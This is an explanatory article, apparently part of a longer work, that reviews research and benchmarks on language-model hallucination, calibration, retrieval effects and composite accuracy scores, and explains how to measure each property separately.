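Yona and colleagues propose that models answer more of these questions but express uncertainty in the answers they are unsure of. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence, which gives the word a fourth meaning. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, withholding them all loses about 60 correct answers, while stating all 100 without qualification misleads readers about 40 times. Adding "probably" to each answer keeps the correct ones and warns readers that any given answer may be wrong.

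They call this "faithful uncertainty". Here "faithful" means true to the model's own state, not to the context. To measure it, an evaluator compares two numbers for each claim:

internal confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the claim

faithfulness = 1 − average of |confidence the wording conveys − internal confidence|

Suppose the library assistant writes "The library closes at 6 pm on Fridays", but four of its ten repeated answers give another time, so its internal confidence is 0.6. If readers take this statement to convey a confidence of 0.95, the score is 0.65. If the assistant instead writes "It probably closes at 6 pm, but I'm not certain", and readers take that to convey 0.65, the score rises to 0.95.

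A model whose internal confidence is nearly always high could score well by never hedging. The main version of the measure prevents this by giving equal weight to each level of internal confidence, so a score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Yona and colleagues consider this goal more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model's internal confidence can be computed from the model without access to the facts. Training a model to meet the goal is still hard, because a fixed set of examples will become inaccurate as training changes what the model knows, and the model may learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure.

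The main objection is that a model can express its confidence accurately and still be wrong. If the assistant learned the old closing time in training, it may answer 6 pm all ten times it is asked. Stating 6 pm without hedging then matches its internal confidence perfectly, even though the answer is false. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. Some researchers hope that better probes will find signs of the truth inside a model even when its answers agree. Yona and colleagues are skeptical, because existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions.

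A model can also express its internal confidence faithfully and still often be wrong. Suppose a model is asked each of 100 questions several times, repeats the same answer to a given question every time, never hedges, and gets 60 of the questions right. If readers take its wording to convey complete certainty, its faithfulness is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.40 and its AUROC is 0.5. The proposal produces useful warnings only if the model's internal confidence is reasonably calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones. A developer can find that out only by checking a sample of answers against the facts.

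## How retrieved text changes a model's confidence

If the library assistant finds a page of opening hours, it is more likely to be right about the closing time, and it will probably also state higher confidence. Calibration improves only if the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks.

Suppose an assistant answering from memory always states 80% confidence and is right 40% of the time. With search, it always states 95% confidence and is right 75% of the time. The assistant is better calibrated with search, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has halved from 40 percentage points to 20. But it now states its wrong answers with 95% confidence instead of 80%, so readers have less warning that those answers may be wrong.

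The evidence, mostly from small models, suggests that retrieval tends to help calibration when the passages contain the answer and to harm it when they are unhelpful or contradict each other.

### More accurate, and more confident when wrong

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three settings: answering from memory, answering with instructions to use a tool, and answering after training that rewarded correct answers found with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They compared the model's confidence only on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

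| Questions | Setting | Accuracy | Confidence on shared wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Memory | 15.5% | 0.879 |
| NQ | Search, instructions only | 34.3% | 0.901 |
| NQ | Search, trained | 43.1% | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Memory | 18.7% | 0.859 |
| HotpotQA | Search, trained | 27.4% | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Memory | 63.4% | 0.971 |
| MATH-500 | Code, trained | 77.0% | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues conclude that search makes calibration worse. The table shows that the model became more confident on questions it couldn't answer, but calibration depends on all its answers. On NQ, they report an ECE of 0.528 with trained search but none for memory alone. If 0.879 was typical of all the model's answers from memory, its average confidence was about 0.72 above its accuracy. By that estimate, search narrowed the gap, but it was still very large.

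Better search can narrow the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy much further. Average confidence can't exceed 1, so a model's average overconfidence can't exceed its share of wrong answers. On SimpleQA Verified, the trained model was right 34.8% of the time when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.610. With live web search it was right 76.2% of the time, so its average confidence could be at most 0.24 above its accuracy.

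Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Xuan and colleagues explain this by noting that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search engine nearly always returns something, even if it is irrelevant. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The two tools were also used on different kinds of questions, which may account for some of the difference.

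The researchers then added stated confidence to the training reward. One version, which used the same reward formula as Guo, Gu and colleagues, cut the ECE on NQ to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. This formula gives 0 to any answer stated with zero confidence, whether right or wrong, so a model can avoid every penalty without getting anything right. The team's preferred reward gives at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. It reduced the ECE only to 0.303, but accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%.

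### A Brier score too high for overconfidence

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) also concludes that search makes models overconfident. Four commercial models answered 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, with and without built-in web search, and stated their confidence each time. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.755 to 0.907, but its Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.29.

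Overconfidence cannot explain that Brier score. A wrong answer adds the most when its confidence is 1, and even then its squared error is only 1. The most that all the wrong answers together can add is their share of the total:

1 − 0.907 = 0.093

At least 0.197 of the 0.29 would have to come from correct answers with low confidence. If those answers all had the same confidence, each would have a squared error of 0.197 ÷ 0.907, or about 0.217. That corresponds to a confidence of about 0.53, so GPT-5 would be severely underconfident on questions it got right.

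The other three models fail the same check:

| Model | Accuracy with search | Most that wrong answers can add | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.868 | 0.132 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.846 | 0.154 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.747 | 0.253 | 0.33 |

GPT-5's reported ECE of 0.17 has a similar problem. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, a difference that can be at most 0.093 here.

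The study's counts are also inconsistent. An accuracy of 0.907 on 783 questions means about 73 wrong answers, but Kale's breakdown of the questions on which GPT-5 searched lists 131 wrong answers. Using 131 raises the ceiling to only 0.167, which is still well below 0.29. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, and it is impossible to tell which, so the study can't be used as evidence on whether search helps or harms calibration.

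### Helpful and unhelpful passages

Controlling what the model receives is a more direct way to study the effect of retrieval. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave sets of passages to models of about 7 billion parameters and varied how many passages contained the answer. The unhelpful passages resembled the question in wording or meaning, as mistaken search results often do. One way they measured confidence was by checking how well 16 sampled answers agreed.

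The table shows results for a Qwen model on Chinese questions. The last column is the Brier score the model would have had if its confidence had always equaled its overall share of correct answers.

| Context | Share of given answers correct | Brier score | Brier score with constant, accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| Ten unhelpful passages | 17% | 0.261 | 0.140 |
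| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 86% | 0.078 | 0.118 |

One helpful passage cut the Brier score by 0.17, more than two thirds. Roughly 0.12 of that came from the model being right more often, which lowers the uncertainty term. The rest came from more informative confidence, since the model now scored better than a constant confidence level would.

The top two rows have similar Brier scores, even though the model did much worse with only unhelpful passages. Its accuracy fell so far in that condition that giving every answer the same low confidence would have scored 0.140. The model scored 0.261 because it was often confident in wrong answers.

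A Llama model showed the same pattern on English questions. Its Brier score was 0.127 without context, 0.192 with ten unhelpful passages and 0.026 when one of the ten was helpful. With one helpful passage among twenty, it was 0.028, so the extra unhelpful passages made almost no difference.

Unhelpful passages also made the Qwen model refuse questions it could have answered from its own knowledge. It refused 35.5% of those questions when all ten passages were unhelpful, and none when it had no context or one helpful passage. The Brier scores above exclude refusals, so they don't reflect this harm.

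Zhou and colleagues reduced needless refusals by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved passages before deciding whether to refuse. For one model trained to refuse when it lacked knowledge, this comparison cut needless refusals to 17.6%, from 46.2% under a simple confidence cut-off.

Stated confidence did not always follow the same pattern. When the Llama model gave a single confidence number with its answer, ten unhelpful passages improved its Brier score from 0.445 to 0.139. The scores exclude refusals, so the model may have improved its score by refusing many questions it would otherwise have got wrong with high confidence. A developer therefore needs to test the confidence measure the system will use.

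### Passages that contradict each other

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied stated confidence in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With passages from ordinary search methods, average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 across models and search methods. To find out why, they gave models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others that a language model had written for the test.

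For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE was 0.093 with the right passage alone. Adding two passages that were related to the question but unhelpful raised it to about 0.14, and adding two irrelevant ones raised it to about 0.16. When the two added passages supported wrong answers, it was between 0.445 and 0.525, depending on the order of the passages.

Contradictory passages did so much harm because the model's confidence stayed about the same when it should have fallen. Unhelpful passages raised average confidence although they added no evidence, which suggests that a longer context can make a model more confident regardless of its content.

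The team proposes three rules for how a model should respond:

- If the passages conflict, it should answer from training, with the confidence it would have had without them.
- If some passages are irrelevant, they should not change its answer or its confidence.
- If no passage is helpful, it should again answer from training.

Training on about 2,000 examples that followed these rules cut Llama's average ECE from 0.411 to 0.266, though its accuracy fell by about 5%. The other three models became slightly more accurate. All four still had an average ECE above 0.25, a level Liu and colleagues call unsatisfactory.

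The rule about conflicts is too simple for some questions. If the library assistant finds two pages that list different hours and one has a later date, it should usually follow the newer page rather than rely on its training. If neither page has a date, low confidence is appropriate.

### Five constraints on uncertainty

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out how a measure of uncertainty should change when a model receives documents. They compare the model's answers with and without the documents, assuming that the documents are true and do not contradict each other.

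In these examples, the library closes at 5 pm on Fridays. The search finds the current hours page in every case except the last, where it finds a page about parking. The right-hand column shows how average uncertainty changed in the experiments.

| Constraint | Answer without the page | Answer with the page | Uncertainty should | Existing measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 pm | 5 pm | Fall | Fell |
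| 2 | 6 pm | 6 pm | Rise | Mostly fell |
| 3 | 6 pm | 5 pm | Fall | Fell |
| 4 | 5 pm | 6 pm | Rise | Mostly fell |
| 5 | 5 pm | 5 pm | Stay about the same | Mixed |

The experiments used two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven measures of uncertainty. Four were based on the probabilities of sampled answers: predictive entropy, semantic entropy (which groups answers by meaning), and a version of each that gives more weight to important tokens. The other three were based on how similar the sampled answers were.

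None of the seven measures met the second or fourth constraint reliably. For example, one similarity measure estimates how many different meanings appear among ten sampled answers. In one test, when Llama 2 replaced a right answer with a wrong one after retrieval, this measure fell from 2.6 to 1.4, meaning that the sampled answers agreed with each other more.

Any measure that falls whenever the model receives text will meet the first and third constraints, so meeting them is weak evidence that a measure works. Even a deliberately irrelevant document lowered average uncertainty. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the same measure fell from 4.25 to 2.28 for Llama 2.

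Results on the fifth constraint depended on the model and the dataset. For Llama 2, only the two token-weighted measures met it even partly. For Mistral, all seven measures met it on PopQA, but not on the other two datasets.

The main test used an answer key to decide which constraint applied, so it treated every wrong answer as one that the documents contradicted. This is a weakness because some documents may have contained nothing relevant, or may even have supported the wrong answer. A second version, which used an entailment model to compare answers with the documents, gave similar results.

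Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty by a factor:

factor = 1.20 − (0.05 × agreement between the two answers + 0.05 × support for the first answer + 0.90 × support for the second)

Agreement and support each range from 0 to 1. If the answer stays the same and the documents fully support it, the correction multiplies uncertainty by 0.20, an 80% decrease. If the answer stays the same but has no support, it multiplies uncertainty by 1.15, a 15% increase. With MiniCheck as the support scorer, the correction raised the similarity measure's AUROC on PopQA from 0.624 to 0.722. This shows better discrimination, but it does not show whether calibration improved, because the scores are not probabilities.

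The correction depends on the documents being true. Suppose the assistant answers "6 pm" from training and gives the same answer after reading the old hours page. The page supports the answer, so the correction cuts its uncertainty by 80%, even though the answer is false. The correction therefore suits a collection that someone keeps up to date better than it suits the open web.

### Larger models with web search

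The largest reported gain from search comes from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), removed the experts' confidence labels, and asked models to choose the right label from "low" to "very high". Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3% and became less prone to choosing labels that were too high.

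Lacombe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that access to information matters more for calibration than longer reasoning. But the test measures whether a model can reproduce the experts' confidence, not whether its own confidence matches its accuracy. The IPCC also prints the labels beside the statements in its public reports, so a model with search may simply have found them.

Forecasting questions avoid this problem because nobody has published the answer yet. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forecast 150 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. Each model forecast each question at five points in the life of its market, with and without search. The search tool returned only results from before the forecast date, and the models did not see the market price.

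The comparison uses the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the market price, and a positive score means it did better. Search raised the overall skill score of all ten models by 0.14 to 0.59, although none beat the market overall. An event turns out the same way whether or not a model searches, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is identical in both conditions. The gains must come from better calibration, better resolution or both, but the published scores don't separate the two.

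The benefit was also uneven. Search lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. It helped all ten models on economic questions but made seven of them worse on politics. GPT-5.2's skill score on politics fell from −0.005 to −0.484, which means its Brier score rose from almost equal to the market's to 48% above it. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each subject had only 30 markets, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

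Agents that search the web over many steps can still be badly overconfident. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li et al., 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. When the better model gave an answer with 90–94% confidence, it was right only 53% of the time. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to say they couldn't find it. The paper also didn't test the agents without search, so the result doesn't show that searching made them overconfident.

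The models' confidence was still useful for ranking answers. Accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%. Ou and colleagues used confidence to decide when an agent should start again, with a limit of ten attempts. They set the cut-off on a separate set of questions, so the method did not depend on the stated percentages being accurate. On BrowseComp, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 33.8% with one attempt to 52.1% with an average of 3.8 attempts. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts reached only 47.5%.

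## Scores that merge the four properties

Many widely published scores combine several of the four properties in one number, so a higher score doesn't show what improved. On BrowseComp, for example, gpt-oss-120b got more questions right once it could restart its search. Its accuracy score doesn't show whether the extra attempts found better evidence or only gave the system more answers to choose from.

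### End-to-end accuracy

End-to-end accuracy is the share of questions that a whole system, from search to final answer, gets right. Suppose two towns each test a library assistant on 100 questions:

| | Evidence in the context | Of these, correct | No evidence in the context | Of these, correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 60 | 54 | 40 | 16 | 70% |
| Southtown | 90 | 66 | 10 | 4 | 70% |

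Northtown's model is right 90% of the time when it has the evidence, but its search often misses the evidence. Southtown's search is much better, but its model gets more than a quarter of questions wrong even when it has the evidence. Northtown's model combined with Southtown's search would be right 85% of the time. Neither town can tell from the two accuracy scores which part to replace.

Accuracy also gives full credit for the 16 answers that Northtown's assistant got right without supporting evidence in the context. It scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer and ignores stated confidence.

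### An average of four accuracies

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests that Google introduced in December 2025, combines four accuracy scores:

- **Grounding** gives the model a document and asks for a long answer based only on that document. One unsupported claim fails the whole response. So does an evasive answer, even if every word of it has support.
- **Multimodal** asks about an image. A response passes if it includes the essential facts on a list written by people, and contradicts neither the list, the image nor common knowledge.
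- **Parametric** asks short questions that the model must answer from memory. The answers all appear in Wikipedia, but none of five open-weight models got them right.
- **Search** asks questions that usually require several linked facts, and gives every model the same web search tool.

Grounding mostly measures support, and Parametric measures truth. Multimodal combines truth with completeness, and Search has all the ambiguity of end-to-end accuracy. The FACTS Score is the plain average of the four. Two models from 2025, both since superseded, show how much it can conceal:

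| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 50.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |

The two averages are so close that chance could explain the difference. But Gemini 2.5 Flash leads by 34 points on Grounding, and o3 leads by 26 on Parametric. A law firm that wants summaries of its own contracts should prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash, while someone who wants quiz answers without a search should prefer o3.

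The paper acknowledges that analyzing the tests separately "yields the most complete insight", but its leaderboard features the average most prominently to make models easier to compare. It also argues that a good test should cover several abilities, because a model that summarizes documents well may be poor at answering from memory. Averaging stops a model from reaching the top on one ability alone, but it also gives each ability a quarter of the weight, which will suit few actual uses.

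Even a single component can mislead. On Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores almost twice as high as GPT-5 mini, but the detailed results show how differently the two behave:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | about 64% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | about 16% | 67.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about four times as many wrong answers. The headline score ignores this because it treats wrong answers and refusals alike.

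The choice of questions and judges also affects scores. For the Search test, Google removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably lowered that model's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are the judges for Grounding. Google uses two judges because models tend to favor their own outputs.

Neither judge is very accurate. The published figures imply that, in a check against 320 human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half of the ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 17% of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught about two thirds and wrongly rejected 27%. A Grounding score of 69.9 therefore doesn't mean that 69.9% of the responses were grounded.

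### What to divide by in a hallucination rate

A hallucination rate may count unsupported content, contradictions of the context (impossible when there is no context) or false content. Researchers who count false answers still have to decide what to divide them by. Suppose Model X and Model Y each answer 100 questions and each give 20 false answers:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 20 |
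| Wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 100% | 25% |

People could reasonably call any of the three percentages a hallucination rate. The models tie on one, Model X looks better on another, and Model Y looks far better on the third.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the last of these. Their benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, launched with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models receive no documents or tools, and the instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark has three main scores:

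accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It is not the chance that a user will receive a false answer. Model X never abstains, so its rate is 100% even though 80% of its answers are right. Model Y has a rate of 25%, but half of the answers it gives are wrong.

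Journalists can misread this rate. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so about 40% of all its responses were wrong. The two figures can't both be shares of all answers, since they add up to 142%.

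Current results show the same effect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the late-2026 version, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy, at 79%, and the index, now called the Net Score, at 67. The gap implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong. Dividing this by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it declines nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

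### Subtracting wrong answers from right ones

The Omniscience Index avoids some of these problems because it also gives credit for correct answers. Model X scores 60 and Model Y scores 0. Ranking models by the index can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' results from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third on the index with 20, which implies about 37% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was slightly less accurate but led the index with 33, so at most about 23% of its responses were wrong.

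Very different models can still have the same index. A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, and so does one that never answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that only three of the 36 models they tested in 2025 scored above 0, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

Even the leaders reached similar scores for different reasons. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

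### Neither score uses stated confidence

Jackson and colleagues describe their benchmark as a measure of "knowledge calibration" and credit the top model's position to "stronger calibration". But the benchmark cannot measure calibration in the strict sense, because it instructs the model to give "JUST the answer" and never collects a confidence estimate.

Suppose Model X had also stated 80% confidence in each of its 100 answers. It would have been perfectly calibrated, because 80 of them were right. If it had stated 100% instead, it would have been overconfident by 20 percentage points. In both cases its hallucination rate would have been 100% and its index 60, because the formulas use only counts of answers.

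The grading can also discard uncertainty that a model expresses. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. The sample response says that the model doesn't know, but that the proposer "could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The grader must mark this "not attempted", the same as a bare refusal.

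An abstention gives some information about a model's confidence. A model that declines mainly the questions it would have got wrong can discriminate, to some extent, between those and the ones it would have got right. But the evaluator learns only that the model's confidence fell below some unknown cut-off, and doesn't see the answer the model would have given.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

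Both the index and the hallucination rate respond to a problem that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a chance q of being right, its expected scores are:

answering: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

abstaining: 0

Answering is better than abstaining whenever q is above zero. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and under this grading even that guess is worth making. So if two models know the same facts, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will get the higher score.

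Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that developers select and train models to do well on such tests, so adding a few hallucination tests won't remove the incentive to guess.

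Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. If the library assistant's search finds nothing on late fees, right-or-wrong grading still favors a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models will never get everything right, because some questions have no available answer, however good the model or its search.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how this can discourage improvements. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced accuracy. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the check out.

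The argument shows that the way benchmarks grade answers gives models an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show how much of a real model's guessing comes from that incentive, since models can also be wrong while highly confident.

### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

An evaluator can remove the incentive with the kind of penalty that Wei and colleagues suggest for SimpleQA, which subtracts L points for each wrong answer and none for an abstention. The expected score for answering becomes:

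q − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero only if q is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets t equal to that fraction and solves for L:

t = L ÷ (1 + L)

t + tL = L

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

The table shows the penalty for several thresholds and the expected score for an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% |
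|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Giving credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their 2026 experiments because it is easier to understand.

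They also propose telling the model the scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when a test has no penalty for wrong answers and abstain when the penalty is heavy, as students do in exams. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors and often abstained. With an open rubric, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

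By this standard, AA-Omniscience is only partly open. Its index subtracts 1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. But the instructions say only that abstaining is better than being wrong, so a model that follows them by answering only when it is at least 80% sure will lose points. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold for answering to one third.

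### A single score that includes confidence

A penalty with one threshold shows only whether a model's confidence was above or below that threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing results at several thresholds to check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. They call this "behavioral calibration".

If a model states its confidence, an evaluator can calculate the result for every threshold at once. Using the version that gives credit for abstaining, the evaluator counts the model as answering at every threshold below its stated confidence, s, and abstaining at every threshold above it. The average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then:

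average score = (1 + outcome − (s − outcome)²) ÷ 2

One way to score an answer is (1 + outcome − (confidence − outcome)²) / 2, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.98 and a wrong one 0.18. The squared term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score, so averaging this score over many answers ranks systems by accuracy minus Brier score.

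In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models with a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score. They report that this reward improves both accuracy and calibration, while rewarding correctness alone often makes calibration worse.

A score that includes confidence, such as accuracy minus the Brier score, still merges properties. A perfectly calibrated system that is right 60% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.15 gets 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. A system that is right 70% of the time but always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.25, so it also gets 0.45. The equal scores don't show that the second system is right more often or that the first system's confidence is a better guide to when it may be wrong.

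### What each score hides

| Score | What moves it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end accuracy | Search, reading, parametric knowledge and willingness to guess | Which part failed, whether the answer had support, and how many failures were abstentions |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Knowledge and the choice of which questions to answer | How many questions the system declined |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | Knowledge and abstention | Whether the remaining responses were correct or abstentions |
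| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer | How much the model knows, and how many false answers users receive |
| FACTS Score | Any of its four tests | Strengths and weaknesses that cancel out, and wrong answers as opposed to refusals |
| Omniscience Index or Net Score | Correct answers minus wrong ones | Whether a low score comes from errors or from abstentions |
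| Accuracy minus Brier score | Knowledge, calibration and discrimination | Which of the three changed |

None of these scores measures retrieval coverage separately, and only the last one uses stated confidence.

### When one number is the right choice

A town can install only one assistant, so it has to rank the candidates. If no candidate leads on all four separate scores, somebody still has to decide how much each score matters, and others can at least see that decision if it is made in a published formula.

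Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* similarly defends its overall index as a "helpful synthesis" for comparing models, while acknowledging that it may not suit every use. The late-2026 index gives 10% of its weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Because the weights are public, anyone can calculate their effects. On these two measures, Model X would get 8 points out of 15 and Model Y 5.75. A model that declined every question would get 5, almost as many as Model Y, which is a good reason to question the weights.

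Combining properties can also make scores harder to game. A model can get perfect support by writing one vague sentence, or avoid all errors by never answering. FACTS Grounding disqualifies responses that don't address the request, so vague answers no longer help. Yona and colleagues, who stress how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining, accept the Omniscience Index as a summary for much the same reason.

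The case for a single score is strongest when the costs of errors are known. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and an abstention does neither, the value of a system is:

value = correct answers − L × wrong answers

On the FACTS Parametric questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher than GPT-5 mini if L, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is below about 0.3, and lower if L is above that. At L = 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores about −34 per 100 questions. GPT-5 mini scores about 0, so it would be no more useful than a system that declined every question.

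Some errors are too serious for accuracy elsewhere to offset. One invented fact, for example, can force a lawyer to withdraw an otherwise accurate filing. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, which checks finished documents against their sources and gives no credit for a task if the document contains a material hallucination.

The harm done by a wrong answer also varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of an elevator. In the library example, a visitor who is given the wrong closing time may waste a trip, while one who wrongly expects a late fee only brings money they don't need. The town could set a penalty of 3 for wrong answers about closing times and 0.5 for wrong answers about fees, but to calculate the total it would need separate counts of correct, wrong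 and declined answers for each kind of question.

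## How to measure each property separately

An evaluator can measure all four properties separately on a single sample of questions. The 2025 TREC evaluation, described by Upadhyay and colleagues, did part of this by treating the relevance of documents, the completeness of answers and the support for each sentence as separate tasks. It had no task for truth or confidence, so an evaluator has to add those.

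### Labelling one sample

1. Draw questions at random from real use. Write down the nuggets each one needs before running any search.
2. Run the system and save the date, the full context, the answer, its citations and any refusal.
3. Split each answer into claims and fix the list, so that every later label applies to the same claims.
4. Ask the system how likely each claim is to be true, and save the number before anyone grades the answer.
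5. Give a labeller the nuggets and the context, but not the answer. They mark which nuggets the context contains.
6. Give another labeller the claims and the context. They mark whether the context entails each claim, even if they know the claim is false.
7. Give someone who has not seen the context the claims, the question and its date. They check each claim against other sources and mark it true, false or unverifiable.
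8. Join the labels for each question and claim.

The truth labeller must not see the context, the citations or the system's confidence, because someone who has just read the old hours page will probably mark "6 pm" as true. A labeller who hasn't been shown that page could still find it on the town's website, so labellers also need instructions to check how current a source is.

If the system refuses to answer, the support and truth labels stay blank. Source use needs a separate experiment, such as the planting test.

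### A sample of 600 claims

Suppose an evaluator labels 100 answers with six claims each:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 486 | 54 | 540 |
| **Unsupported** | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| **Total** | 522 | 78 | 600 |

Of the 600 claims, 540 (90%) are supported and 522 (87%) are true. The system's mean confidence is 0.95, which is 0.08 above the share of claims that are true. Answering the 100 questions requires 400 nuggets in total, and the contexts contain 320 of them, so retrieval coverage is 80%.

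Each of the 80 missing nuggets is either absent from the collection or was missed by the search, and the evaluator can find out which by looking for it in the collection by hand.

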